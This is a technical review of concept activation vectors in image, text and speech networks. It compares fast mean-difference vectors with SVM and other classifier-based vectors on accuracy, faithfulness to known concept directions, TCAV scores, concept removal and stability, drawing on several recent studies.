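The chest X-ray test, mentioned earlier for its timings, covers more specialised concepts than Broden's visually simple textures. Schmalwasser and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet-121 on part of MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays with radiology reports. Software extracted concepts such as "pleural fluid" and "heart size" from the reports. The researchers then computed vectors in the network's four main blocks with FastCAV, a linear SVM and sparse logistic regression, a method used in earlier work on medical concepts.

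| Method | Time per vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FastCAV | 0.006 s | 72% |
| SVM | 0.439 s | 71% |
| Sparse logistic regression | 6.370 s | 72% |

Results for 16 individual concepts after the third block look similar. FastCAV was the most accurate method for six of them. The SVM and sparse logistic regression were each the most accurate for four, and they tied for first on the other two. Some gaps were large, such as for "blunt", where FastCAV reached 72% and sparse logistic regression 59%. For "cephalization", FastCAV also reached 72%, but both other methods were eight points higher. The standard deviations were between 5 and 16 points, so most of these rankings could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

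The low accuracies limit how well this test can compare the methods. A radiologist may leave out a visible finding, so the random set can contain unlabelled examples of the concept. These missing labels lower the measured accuracy of every method and can hide differences between them.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also tried replacing the random images with X-rays whose reports ruled the concept out. Accuracy fell for all three methods, though they had expected it to improve. They suspect a problem with how they sampled the negative examples. Another possible reason is that radiologists tend to mention the absence of a finding when they had some reason to look for it, so these X-rays may resemble the positive examples more than random images do.

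### An independent benchmark

No other group appears to have published a replication of the Broden experiment. The closest independent evidence is a benchmark by Zaigrajew and colleagues that included FastCAV and a linear SVM. They used the final 768-dimensional outputs of the pretrained networks DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP. Their concepts included 39 face attributes from the CelebA photo collection, such as eyeglasses, and four features of skin images from the ISIC collection, such as hair or a ruler next to the lesion. Each set had up to 500 images.

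The methods were compared by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher along the vector than a random picture without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the offset does not affect it, and any difference between methods comes from the direction of the vector.

| Images | Network | FastCAV | SVM |
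|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | DINOv2 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| CelebA | CLIP | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SigLIP | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| ISIC | DINOv2 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| ISIC | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| ISIC | SigLIP | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The SVM was better than FastCAV every time, by 0.05 on CelebA and by 0.05 to 0.09 on ISIC. The ISIC averages are less reliable because they cover only four concepts. Zaigrajew and colleagues also trained two nonlinear classifiers, which did no better than the SVM on average. The SVM therefore captured nearly all the information in the activations that any of these methods could use to detect the concepts, and FastCAV captured less of it.

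This contradicts the Broden results less than it seems to, because the conditions were more favourable to a trained classifier. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried 20 penalty values for every SVM. A classifier can also learn much more about how activations vary together from up to 1,000 examples in 768 dimensions than from 120 examples in 100,352 dimensions. On CelebA, the mean-difference methods stopped improving at about 300 images per set, while the SVM was still improving as the sets approached 500. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 images per concept, but they based this on how FastCAV's accuracy changed with set size, so it doesn't help an analyst with 500 images choose between methods.

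FastCAV's speed also matters less in such a small space. On Waterbirds, another collection in the benchmark, the SVM took 0.5 to 1.2 seconds per concept vector. Someone studying a few dozen concepts, with several hundred labelled images and one short output vector per image, has little reason to accept FastCAV's lower AUC.

Other researchers have used mean-difference vectors for new purposes. *ConEx* (2026) uses them to draw saliency maps for concepts, because an earlier study found them more robust to perturbations than classifier vectors. This shows that people find the vectors useful, but it does not replicate the accuracy results.

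### TCAV scores

Most analysts compute CAVs to get explanations, and similar vectors do not guarantee similar explanations. Suppose two vectors have a cosine of *c*, and the gradients of a class output point in all directions equally often. The share of pictures for which the two sensitivities have opposite signs is then

$$\frac{\arccos c}{\pi}.$$

If gradients pointed in random directions, a cosine of 0.85 between the fast and standard vectors would flip the sign of the sensitivity for 18% of pictures. The TCAV score may stay the same if as many sensitivities turn positive as turn negative. However, real gradients for one class often resemble each other, so the sensitivities may all change sign together or not at all. One therefore has to compare the scores directly.

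Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated an experiment by Kim and colleagues on GoogleNet. For the class "ladybug", they plotted the scores of the concepts polka-dotted, striped and zigzagged at several layers. With both the fast method and standard training, polka-dotted scored highest in the earlier layers, and polka-dotted and striped scored higher than zigzagged in the later ones. They suggest that stripes matter because many ladybug photographs contain blades of grass, but they did not test this. In further plots, both methods showed the expected associations: red for ladybugs and fire engines, blue for police vans and stripes for zebras.

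Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the scores but judged their similarity by looking at bar charts. On their project page, they call the insights "consistent" without giving a figure for how closely the scores match. They could easily have computed a correlation across all concepts and layers, and the share of concepts that pass the significance test with one method but fail it with the other. The bar charts show that FastCAV's scores varied less between repetitions in most cases.

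The choice of examples also makes agreement likely. Red is so strongly associated with fire engines that even a fairly inaccurate vector for red should get a high score. A harder test would use concepts whose effect is small or unknown, because analysts need the explanation most in those cases. FastCAV passed an easy test, and the results don't show how often it would change a close decision.

### Automatic concept discovery

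The second application was Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019. ACE finds concepts without anyone naming them first. It cuts pictures of one class into patches at several resolutions and groups patches that look alike. One group might contain pieces of striped fin, for example. ACE discards unsuitable groups, computes a CAV for each remaining group, using it as a concept set, and ranks the groups by TCAV score. A person then looks at the top groups and decides what they represent.

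Schmalwasser and colleagues ran ACE on one layer of Inception-v3 with each type of vector. The table lists the four highest scores for three classes.

| Class | Method | Highest | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lionfish | FastCAV | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Lionfish | SVM | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Zebra | FastCAV | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Zebra | SVM | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
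| Police van | FastCAV | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Police van | SVM | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

FastCAV's score is higher than the SVM's in all 12 pairs, by 0.05 on average. The average difference is about 0.03 for lionfish and zebra but 0.09 for police van. Keeping only concepts that score above 0.79 would retain all four police van concepts with FastCAV and none with the SVM. Scores from the two methods are therefore not interchangeable, and anyone switching to FastCAV should recompute old scores before comparing them with new ones.

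Noise in the SVM-CAVs could explain the consistent difference. Random errors in a vector can flip the signs of some sensitivities, which tends to pull a high score towards 0.5. If so, FastCAV's higher scores would be the better estimates. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and a bias in the direction FastCAV computes could also raise its scores.

The table ranks the concepts separately for each method, so two scores with the same rank may belong to different groups of patches. To check that the groups match, Schmalwasser and colleagues looked at the top-ranked patches and found them similar, with stripes among the leading concepts for lionfish under both methods. They also counted the relevant concepts:

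| Class | FastCAV | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Lionfish | 22 | 24 |
| Zebra | 19 | 18 |
| Police van | 24 | 22 |

Two lists of concepts can be similar in length even if they contain quite different concepts. The number of concepts the lists share would be more informative, but it is not reported.

Analysts can easily make these comparisons on their own data, because Schmalwasser and colleagues provide a package that replaces Captum's default classifier with FastCAV through a single argument. Running a small part of a study with both methods would show whether the choice changes the study's conclusions.

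### Following concepts through training

A faster method also makes larger studies practical. Schmalwasser and colleagues, for example, followed Broden's textures through the 90 training epochs of a ResNet50, computing vectors at the end of each of the network's four blocks. They describe such analyses as previously infeasible, but by the lower of the two estimates given earlier, the SVM would have taken 4.7 days, which is slow for an exploratory study but possible.

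The average accuracy of the vectors rose during training. It jumped after each drop in the learning rate, every 30 epochs, and so did the network's test accuracy. The third block had the highest share of textures that counted as learned throughout training.

They also ranked the concepts in each block by the area under their accuracy curve over the epochs, so a concept ranks highly if the network learns it early and retains it. "Wave" ranked 1st in the first block, 2nd in the second and 32nd in the last. "Lined" stayed near the top in all four blocks.

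Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers are more likely to learn textures than later ones, as earlier studies had found. In the training study, the last block had the lowest accuracies. Their main comparison fits the conclusion less well, because the last block of an already trained ResNet50 separated textures with 98% accuracy, compared with an average of 89% over five layers. The two networks had different weights, possibly from different training recipes, so the pattern may not hold for every ResNet50.

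They also suggest that the network learns to use these concepts for its predictions, because the two accuracies rise together. Testing this would require measuring sensitivities, such as TCAV scores at a few of the saved epochs.

FastCAV itself might also explain part of the curves. Its accuracy depends on how far apart the set averages are relative to the spread along its vector, so accuracy can rise during training even if a trained classifier could have separated the concept from the start. Fitting ridge classifiers at ten of the 90 epochs, with ten random sets instead of 100, would show whether the jumps and the ranking of the blocks depend on the method. This would require about 19,000 fits instead of 1.7 million.

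## Whether the vector follows the concept

A TCAV score is meaningful only if a small step along the vector changes the activations as the concept would. High classifier accuracy does not guarantee this, because training can turn the vector away from the concept to cancel a distractor, as happened with the SVM and brightness in the striped-picture example.

The direction of a classifier's weights also depends on the units of the activations. Suppose the concept's direction is (1, 1), and logistic regression without a penalty also finds the weights (1, 1). If the first activation were ten times as large, the concept's direction would be (10, 1), but the weights would become (0.1, 1), because these weights give every picture the same score as before. The accuracy would stay the same, while the cosine between the weights and the concept would fall from 1 to 0.20. The difference of means would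 become (10, 1) and still match the concept.

Pahde and colleagues prove this result for logistic regression and note that researchers rarely rescale activations before fitting a CAV. In trained networks, they find that classifier vectors deviate more from the concept along activations with larger variance. Mean-difference vectors do not show this pattern.

### Tests with a known concept direction

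To measure faithfulness, Pahde and colleagues built three datasets in which they could add or remove a concept without changing the rest of the image.

- ISIC2019 contains 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight diagnostic classes. They wrote a timestamp onto 1% of the melanoma pictures.
- The Pediatric Bone Age collection contains 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, which they sorted into five age groups. They brightened 20% of the X-rays in one group.
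- FunnyBirds is a generator of cartoon birds. They defined ten classes by a single part each, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, and chose all other parts at random. To remove the concept, they swapped the defining part for another random one.

Each pair of pictures, with and without the concept, gives one difference in activations. The alignment of a CAV is its average cosine similarity with these differences. Even the best possible vector scores below 1 if the concept changes the activations in different directions in different pictures.

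They compared the mean-difference vector with vectors from an SVM, ridge regression, logistic regression and lasso (least-squares regression with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights). On VGG16, the mean-difference vector was closer to the known direction than the SVM's at all 13 convolutional layers and on all three datasets, although the SVM separated the two sets better. The other convolutional networks showed the same trend. Dividing each activation by its maximum before the fit brought the classifiers' vectors closer to the known direction, but the mean-difference vector was still closer.

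It also coped better with wrong labels. When Pahde and colleagues labelled a growing share of clean skin pictures as having a timestamp, the classifiers' vectors got worse quickly and the mean difference hardly changed. The formula explains why. If a share *p* of the concept set are really random pictures, the expected difference is

$$(1-p)\,m_c + p\,m_r - m_r = (1-p)(m_c - m_r),$$

which is shorter but has the same direction.

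### Effects on TCAV scores and on correcting a network

An unfaithful vector can make a network appear sensitive to a concept that it ignores. Pahde and colleagues show this with a linear model that takes two activations and separates its classes along (1, −1). The model ignores the concept because the concept moves the activations along (1, 1), at a right angle to that direction. The sensitivity measured with the mean-difference vector was zero regardless of the distractor's angle, but with the SVM's vector it was positive or negative depending on that angle.

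A concept that a linear model does not use can still get a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, because the model's gradient is the same for every input. Repeating the fit with new random sets would not reveal the error, because the distractor tilts the vector the same way each time.

A network has to use the defining part to classify FunnyBirds images, since nothing else distinguishes the classes, so TCAV scores should be far from 0.5. Pahde and colleagues computed 500 vectors per concept and method and measured how far the scores were from 0.5. Mean-difference vectors reached the maximum distance of 0.5 on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, but classifier vectors did not, even though most of the classifiers were over 90% accurate on new pictures. Every method reached the maximum on ResNet18, where the sensitivity was positive across the whole 7 × 7 grid, so noise at a few positions could not change the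 sign of the sum.

This measure is rather lenient, because a score of 0 is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, so a vector that always pointed the wrong way would get the best possible result. The SVM's vector did give a negative total for some wing concepts on VGG16, although the network must have been using the wing to recognise the class.

The second application was to stop a network from relying on an artifact such as the timestamp. The method they used, Right Reason ClArC, trains the network further with an extra loss,

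$$\big(\nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

which penalises any sensitivity along the artifact's CAV. If *v* points elsewhere, the training penalises the wrong features. The table gives the accuracy in percent on test pictures that all contain the artifact.

| Network and artifact | No correction | SVM | Best trained classifier | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, brightness | 50 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
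| VGG16, timestamp | 28 | 36 | 37 | 69 |
| ResNet50, brightness | 48 | 55 | 55 | 59 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 51 | 68 | 69 | 71 |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55 | 65 | 67 | 72 |
| Vision transformer, brightness | 38 | 48 | 62 | 61 |
| Vision transformer, timestamp | 67 | 61 | 72 | 73 |

The mean difference gave the best result or tied for it in seven of the eight rows. Its lead over the best classifier was 32 points for the timestamp on VGG16 and at most 5 points everywhere else, so the average gain depends heavily on that one case. On VGG16, correcting for brightness with the SVM lowered the accuracy on unaltered X-rays from 78% to 69%, while correcting with the mean difference left it at 78%.

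They repeated the test with band-aids, which occur naturally in ISIC2019. For VGG16, accuracy on pictures with a band-aid rose from 75% to 79% with the mean difference and to 76–78% with the classifiers. On the other three networks in the table, no method changed this accuracy by more than one percentage point, probably because those networks hardly relied on band-aids.

These experiments are strong evidence about distractors, because the true direction is known. However, the experimenters chose which pictures got a timestamp or extra brightness, so within a class the artifact had no connection with anything else in the picture. In a collection of striped photographs, distractors are usually connected with other things in the picture.

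### Attributes that come with the concept

If most of the striped pictures show zebras on grass, the mean difference between the concept set and the random set includes grass as well as stripes. An attribute that is more common in one set than in the other is a confounder, and averaging more pictures of the same kind does not remove it.

For example, let stripes move two activations by (2, 0) and a grassy background by (0, 3). Each activation also has independent noise with a variance of 0.25. If a share $g_c$ of the concept set and a share $g_r$ of the random set show grass, the expected mean difference is

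$$\big(2,\; 3(g_c - g_r)\big).$$

The table compares its faithfulness with that of Fisher's discriminant, which here divides each entry by the variance of that activation within the sets. Both columns are calculated assuming that the averages and variances are known exactly.

| Grass in concept set | Grass in random set | Mean difference | Faithfulness, mean difference | Faithfulness, discriminant |
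|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (2, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 50% | (2, 1.2) | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 10% | (2, 2.4) | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | (2, 2.94) | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0% | (2, 3) | 0.55 | 0.55 |

In the third row, the mean difference points more towards grass than towards stripes. The discriminant does much better because it gives less weight to grass, which varies within each set. One striped picture in ten has no grass, and one random picture in ten has some. The last row has no such exceptions, so no method could determine from these pictures which of the two attributes is the concept.

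A trained classifier will usually do worse than the last column suggests. With 60 concept pictures, the third row has about six exceptions, and there are many other ways to separate the sets in a layer with 100,000 dimensions. The classifier's advantage over the mean difference should grow as the sets get larger.

The mean difference does better when several activations share noise, while a classifier does better when there are confounders, provided the examples include enough exceptions. An analyst can also deal with a confounder by choosing different pictures. If the random set showed as much grass as the concept set, the mean difference would be exactly right.

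### The choice of random set

The random set therefore has as much influence on a mean-difference vector as the concept set. If 90% of the striped pictures show grass, a random set with 10% grass gives (2, 2.4), and one of only meadows gives (2, −0.3). The second vector points slightly away from grass, even though the concept pictures are the same.

In their 2025 paper on the distribution of CAVs, Schnoor and colleagues call the non-concept distribution rather arbitrary and say that earlier work had largely overlooked it. If the non-concept average shifts, the expected mean-difference vector shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction. Drawing 500 random sets from one pool averages out the random variation between sets, but the vectors still share any peculiarities of the pool.

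They illustrate the worst case with an attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. They chose a sign for each of three classes, then manipulated the CAV to push the sensitivities for those classes away from the chosen signs. This shows that someone who controls the vector can produce misleading explanations. The experiment does not measure how much scores vary between sensible choices of random images, which they leave for later work.

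*Explaining Explainability* reports that the choice of negative examples substantially affected what a CAV meant in a melanoma classification task. Kim and colleagues deliberately use this dependence in their relative CAVs.

### High accuracy without the concept

Confounders appear to be common in real photographs. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied 148 kinds of object from Broden, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each one, they trained logistic regression without a penalty on activations from a late block of ResNet50, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. The regression separated the training pictures perfectly for all 148 concepts, but as explained earlier, a perfect fit in so many dimensions is no evidence that the vectors follow their concepts.

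Held-out accuracy is more informative, but they show that it can mislead too. For each concept, they looked for pictures without the object that the classifier labelled positive. For "car", these false positives tended to show roads and buildings. They then trained a second classifier with 50 of the false positives in place of the concept set. Although its training set had no examples of the concept, the second classifier detected the concept with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the first. Guessing gives 50%, so the second classifier kept about three quarters of the first one's advantage over chance.

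The vectors of the two classifiers had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for sink and toilet, which often appear in the same room. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take the high similarity between the two classifiers' vectors as a sign that ordinary classifiers rely heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

The cosine is weaker evidence than the accuracy, though. The second classifier's training pictures were selected because they fell on the positive side of the first classifier's boundary, which alone makes the two vectors more similar. Some false positives may also share real parts of the concept. Those for "dog" appear to share features of other living animals, and it is debatable whether a dog detector that responds to fur has learned something spurious.

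### Measures of alignment on real photographs

Nobody knows the true direction for "car" in ResNet50, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three indirect measures. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test pictures whose background they replaced with a random picture that lacks the concept. To compute the segmentation score, they divide a vector's response to a picture among the grid positions and take the share of the positive response that falls on the object. Augmentation robustness is based on how much the response changes after an edit that leaves the concept intact, such as flipping the picture.

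They also fitted two kinds of vector that use outlines of the objects. A segmentation vector is trained to respond only at the positions the object covers. A mixed vector averages a classifier vector and a segmentation vector. The table gives their results in percent for 50 pictures per set. The pooled versions use the same weight at every position in a channel.

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Response on the object |
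|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Mean difference | 80.4 | 53.5 | 14.3 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Mixed | 83.1 | 57.1 | 19.3 |
| Classifier, pooled | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Mean difference, pooled | 82.3 | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| Segmentation, pooled | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |
| Mixed, pooled | 84.8 | 58.6 | 20.5 |

The mean difference had the lowest hard accuracy in both halves of the table, trailing the classifier by 1.6 points without pooling and 3.2 points with it. These gaps are larger than the variation between the five repetitions, but small compared with the drop of about 27 points for both methods when the background changed. The results therefore give more reason for caution about CAVs in general than about fast methods in particular.

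The fall may also make the problem look worse than it is. Pasting an object onto a new background can shift all the scores in one direction. An offset that suited the original pictures would then be wrong, even if the vector still ranked the pictures well. The area under the ROC curve does not depend on the offset, so it would have shown how much of the fall comes from the vector itself.

Segmentation vectors had the best hard accuracy. Their high share of response on the object is less surprising, because the fit optimises for it. They need an outline for every concept picture, which takes longer to draw than any classifier takes to train, and they only make sense for concepts with a location in the picture. The mixed vectors kept the accuracy of a classifier and gained two points of hard accuracy without pooling. Pooling is the practical choice for an analyst without outlines, since it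 improved both the classifier and the mean difference on all three measures in the table.

The robustness scores, which range from 0.91 to 1.00, are harder to use. The score is

$$1 - \frac{|v \cdot \Delta|}{\lVert \Delta \rVert},$$

averaged over pictures, where Δ is the change in activations that the edit causes. In 100,352 dimensions, a completely random vector would be almost perpendicular to any Δ and score about 0.997. That beats every fitted vector on added noise, on the removal of colour and on new backgrounds. A high value therefore means little unless the vector also detects the concept.

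Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the number of pictures per set from 10 to 250. With 10, the mean difference and the classifier gave almost the same vector. With more pictures, the classifier kept improving while the mean difference levelled off. This agrees with the grass example, where a classifier, unlike an average, can learn from exceptions. The researchers recommend mean differences when examples are scarce and classifiers when there are plenty.

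The choice of method had less effect on the explanations. In a test of the concept "dog" on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, dog breeds had TCAV scores of around 0.7 with every method, and the methods' scores differed mostly by a small constant shift. With pooled vectors, the scores were nearly identical.

### Detecting a concept and removing it

*A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) compared five ways to find the part of activation space that represents a concept. The concepts can have more than two classes, so each method returns a subspace that may span several directions. The comparison used BERT, a text model, and HuBERT, a speech model.

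Logistic regression and LDA each return the direction of their weights. A third method takes the subspace that contains the class averages. The fourth uses the covariance between activations and class labels, which for two classes gives the mean-difference direction, as the pattern-based CAV does. The fifth, LEACE, comes from research on erasing concepts. It transforms the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, computes the same covariance, and then reverses the transformation.

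To judge a subspace, Naowarat and colleagues trained new linear classifiers on what lay inside it and on what remained after removing it. They used a separate set of data for each of three steps: estimating the subspace, training the classifiers and testing them. The table shows their results, in percent, for gender in short biographies, each also labeled with one of 28 professions.

| Method | Gender accuracy inside | Gender accuracy after removal | Profession error after removal |
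|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 25.5 |
| LDA | 99.3 | 99.0 | 25.3 |
| Class averages | 99.2 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| Covariance (mean difference) | 99.1 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Random direction | 60.3 | 99.1 | 25.3 |

Classifiers using the full activations predicted gender with 99.1% accuracy and profession with 25.3% error. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time. Every method found a subspace that was enough to detect gender. However, after the direction found by logistic regression was removed, a new classifier could still recover gender from the rest, almost as well as after a random direction was removed. Removing the mean difference left little information about gender that a linear classifier could use.

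That success follows from the arithmetic, because removing the mean difference makes the two averages equal on the data used to compute them. It does not prove that the direction represents only gender. When Naowarat and colleagues removed the covariance subspace for profession, the error in predicting gender rose from 0.9% to 15.2%. With logistic regression, it stayed at 0.8%. Some professions in the biographies have many more women than others, so the averages for the professions also differ in gender, just as the average of the striped pictures differed in grass.

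LEACE did best overall, and its formula shows why. For two classes with a mean difference δ and a covariance matrix Σ of the activations, the part of a centred activation *a* that LEACE removes is

$$\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} a}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\;\delta.$$

The fraction measures how strongly the concept is present along $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the LDA direction. The result points along $\delta$, the mean difference. LEACE thus detects the concept with the kind of vector a trained classifier produces and removes it with the kind a fast method produces. Consistent with this, LEACE's measured accuracy inside the subspace matches LDA's almost exactly for every concept, and its accuracy after removal matches the covariance method's.

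A TCAV score measures how the output changes when the activations move in the direction of the concept. This is more like removing a concept than detecting it, which favors using the mean difference to compute TCAV scores, as long as the two sets differ in little besides the concept.

Not all of these results carried over to new data. In HuBERT, LEACE kept 82.6% accuracy for speech sounds inside its subspace, out of a possible 87.8%. After removal, accuracy was still 29.6%, compared with 7.8% for guessing. LEACE guarantees that removal leaves nothing for a linear classifier to find, but only in the data it was fitted to. For speaker identity, no method generalized well to new speakers. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspace from 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others. LEACE reached only 48.9% accuracy inside the subspace, compared with 79.9% for the full activations, and the remainder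 still gave 54.4%.

### Layers, related concepts and position

*Explaining Explainability* describes three further limits, using skin lesions, ImageNet and a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. It defines a CAV as the vector from a trained linear classifier, so its results do not directly cover fast vectors. Some of its reasoning still applies to them, and Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues provide a few relevant measurements.

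The first limit is inconsistency across layers. Two vectors at different layers are consistent if adding one at the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding the other at the later layer. A common step between layers sets negative values to zero. Raising an activation from −1 to 0 leaves the output of this step at 0, but raising it from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1. No single vector at the later layer can match both changes, whether the earlier vector comes from a fast method or from standard training.

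Mean differences have a small advantage if the step between two layers is purely linear. In that case, averaging the activations before or after the step gives the same result, so applying the step to the unscaled mean difference at the first layer gives exactly the mean difference at the second. This is generally not true of a classifier's weights, as the example with the rescaled activation showed. *Explaining Explainability* recommends computing CAVs at several layers, which is much less work with a fast method.

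Entanglement means that a vector for one concept also responds to another. For instance, a CAV for "striped" may give higher scores to red objects, in which case its TCAV score mixes the effects of stripes and redness. In the melanoma task, entangled concepts made the results impossible to interpret. A recommended check is whether the similarities between CAVs match the expected relations between the concepts.

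Fast vectors may be more prone to this. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that the average cosine between the vectors of different concepts was 0.21 for mean differences and 0.09 for classifiers. With pooling, the figures were 0.36 and 0.07. Some similarity is expected, since a sink and a toilet have something in common, but an average of 0.36 is too high for 148 varied objects. Many of the concept sets may differ from their contrast sets in the same broad way, such as by showing more indoor scenes. Although pooling improved the mean difference on the other measures, an analyst who uses it should compare the vectors of different concepts before interpreting their scores.

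The third limit is the dependence on position mentioned earlier. Mean differences can also depend on position, because the set averages differ most where the concept usually appears. On flipped pictures, mean differences had a robustness of 0.983 and classifiers 0.989. With pooling, these rose to 0.993 and 0.995. Neither method seems much more sensitive to position than the other, though this measure is lenient. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also saw that vectors for "building" often responded to the upper corners of a picture, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. Pooled vectors did this much less.

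## Stability of the vector when the examples are redrawn

Fitting a CAV for stripes twice, with new random photographs the second time, gives two different vectors. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this variation by fitting CAVs with the same concept images and 30 different sets of random photographs. The table gives the stability of both methods, which is the average cosine between those CAVs.

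| Network | FastCAV, layer average | SVM, layer average | FastCAV, pre-final layer | SVM, pre-final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| ResNet50 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| RegNetY | 0.73 | – | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
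| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Averaged over layers, FastCAV's stability is a cosine of 0.60 to 0.83 (53 to 34 degrees), and the SVM's is 0.22 to 0.45 (77 to 63 degrees). At the pre-final layer of EVA-02-L/14, the SVM's average cosine is 0.12 (83 degrees), but its average accuracy is still 95%, so nearly perpendicular vectors can all separate a concept well.

Logistic regression and ridge regression fall between FastCAV and the SVM in stability. In the smaller rerun, again leaving out RegNetY, stability was 0.75 to 0.91 for FastCAV, 0.59 to 0.69 for logistic regression, 0.51 to 0.61 for ridge regression and 0.29 to 0.53 for the SVM. The four methods ranked in this order on every network. LDA varied widely, from 0.08 to 0.56. FastCAV's stability on three of the vision transformers was about 0.14 higher in the rerun than in the main comparison, for no stated reason, so it is safer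 to compare methods only within one experiment.

The chest X-ray test gave a similar result, with an average stability of 0.79 for FastCAV, 0.50 for sparse logistic regression and 0.46 for the SVM. FastCAV was the most stable method for all 16 concepts listed individually.

Schmalwasser and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. First, the concept images stay fixed, so redrawing the random set changes FastCAV's vector only through the global mean, while the SVM has to be retrained from scratch. Second, the SVM's solver visits the examples in random order. The solver cannot be the whole explanation, since ridge regression has an exact solution with no randomness and was still 0.15 to 0.34 less stable than FastCAV.

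### Why two methods can agree when one of them is unstable

On Inception-v3, the FastCAV and SVM vectors had an average agreement of 0.90, although the SVM's vectors had an average cosine of only 0.34 with each other. This is possible because each comparison between the two methods uses the same random set for both, and that set's peculiarities push both vectors in a similar direction.

To see how much this contributes, split the unit vector from draw *r* into two parts,

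$$v_r = s + e_r,$$

where *s* is the average vector over all possible draws and $e_r$ is whatever is specific to this draw. The specific parts average to zero and are independent between draws, so the average cosine between vectors from two draws is $\lVert s \rVert^2$. A method with stability *A* therefore has a shared part of length $\sqrt{A}$ and a specific part with a typical length of $\sqrt{1-A}$. On Inception-v3, these lengths are 0.89 and 0.45 for FastCAV, and 0.58 and 0.81 for the SVM. Most of each SVM-CAV is specific to its random set.

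Now compare the two methods on the same draw, with *B* for the SVM's stability. Their average cosine is the dot product of the shared parts plus the average dot product of the specific parts. If the shared parts point the same way, and so do the specific parts, the result is

$$\sqrt{AB} + \sqrt{(1-A)(1-B)}.$$

This is also the largest possible value, and the source of the limit used earlier to check the agreement figures. For Inception-v3 it gives 0.52 + 0.37 = 0.89, which the reported 0.90 slightly exceeds, as did two of the figures checked earlier. About two fifths of the agreement comes from the specific parts. If FastCAV and the SVM used different random sets, the average cosine could be at most 0.52.

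| Network | Shared parts | Specific parts | Predicted agreement | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14-CLIP | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| EVA-G/14 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

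On the other six networks, the prediction is between 0.03 and 0.11 too high, so at least one pair of parts is not parallel, but the published figures don't show which. If the specific parts were parallel on ConvNeXt-XXL, the shared parts would be 35 degrees apart, and the two methods would find different directions even after averaging over unlimited random sets. Averaging each method's 30 vectors and comparing the two averages would show whether the shared parts are parallel.

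### The variance of a mean difference

Because the concept images stayed fixed, none of these stability figures include the variation that would come from other striped photographs.

For a mean difference, the variation from both sets is easy to calculate. Let $S_c$ and $S_r$ be the covariance matrices of the activations for concept images and random images. The average of $n_c$ independent concept images has covariance $S_c/n_c$, and the average of $n_r$ random images has covariance $S_r/n_r$. If the analyst draws the two sets independently, the covariances add, as Schnoor and colleagues also show in *Concept activation vectors*. Summing the variances of all entries gives the total variance of the unscaled vector:

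$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_c)}{n_c} + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_r)}{n_r},$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With fixed concept images, only the second term remains.

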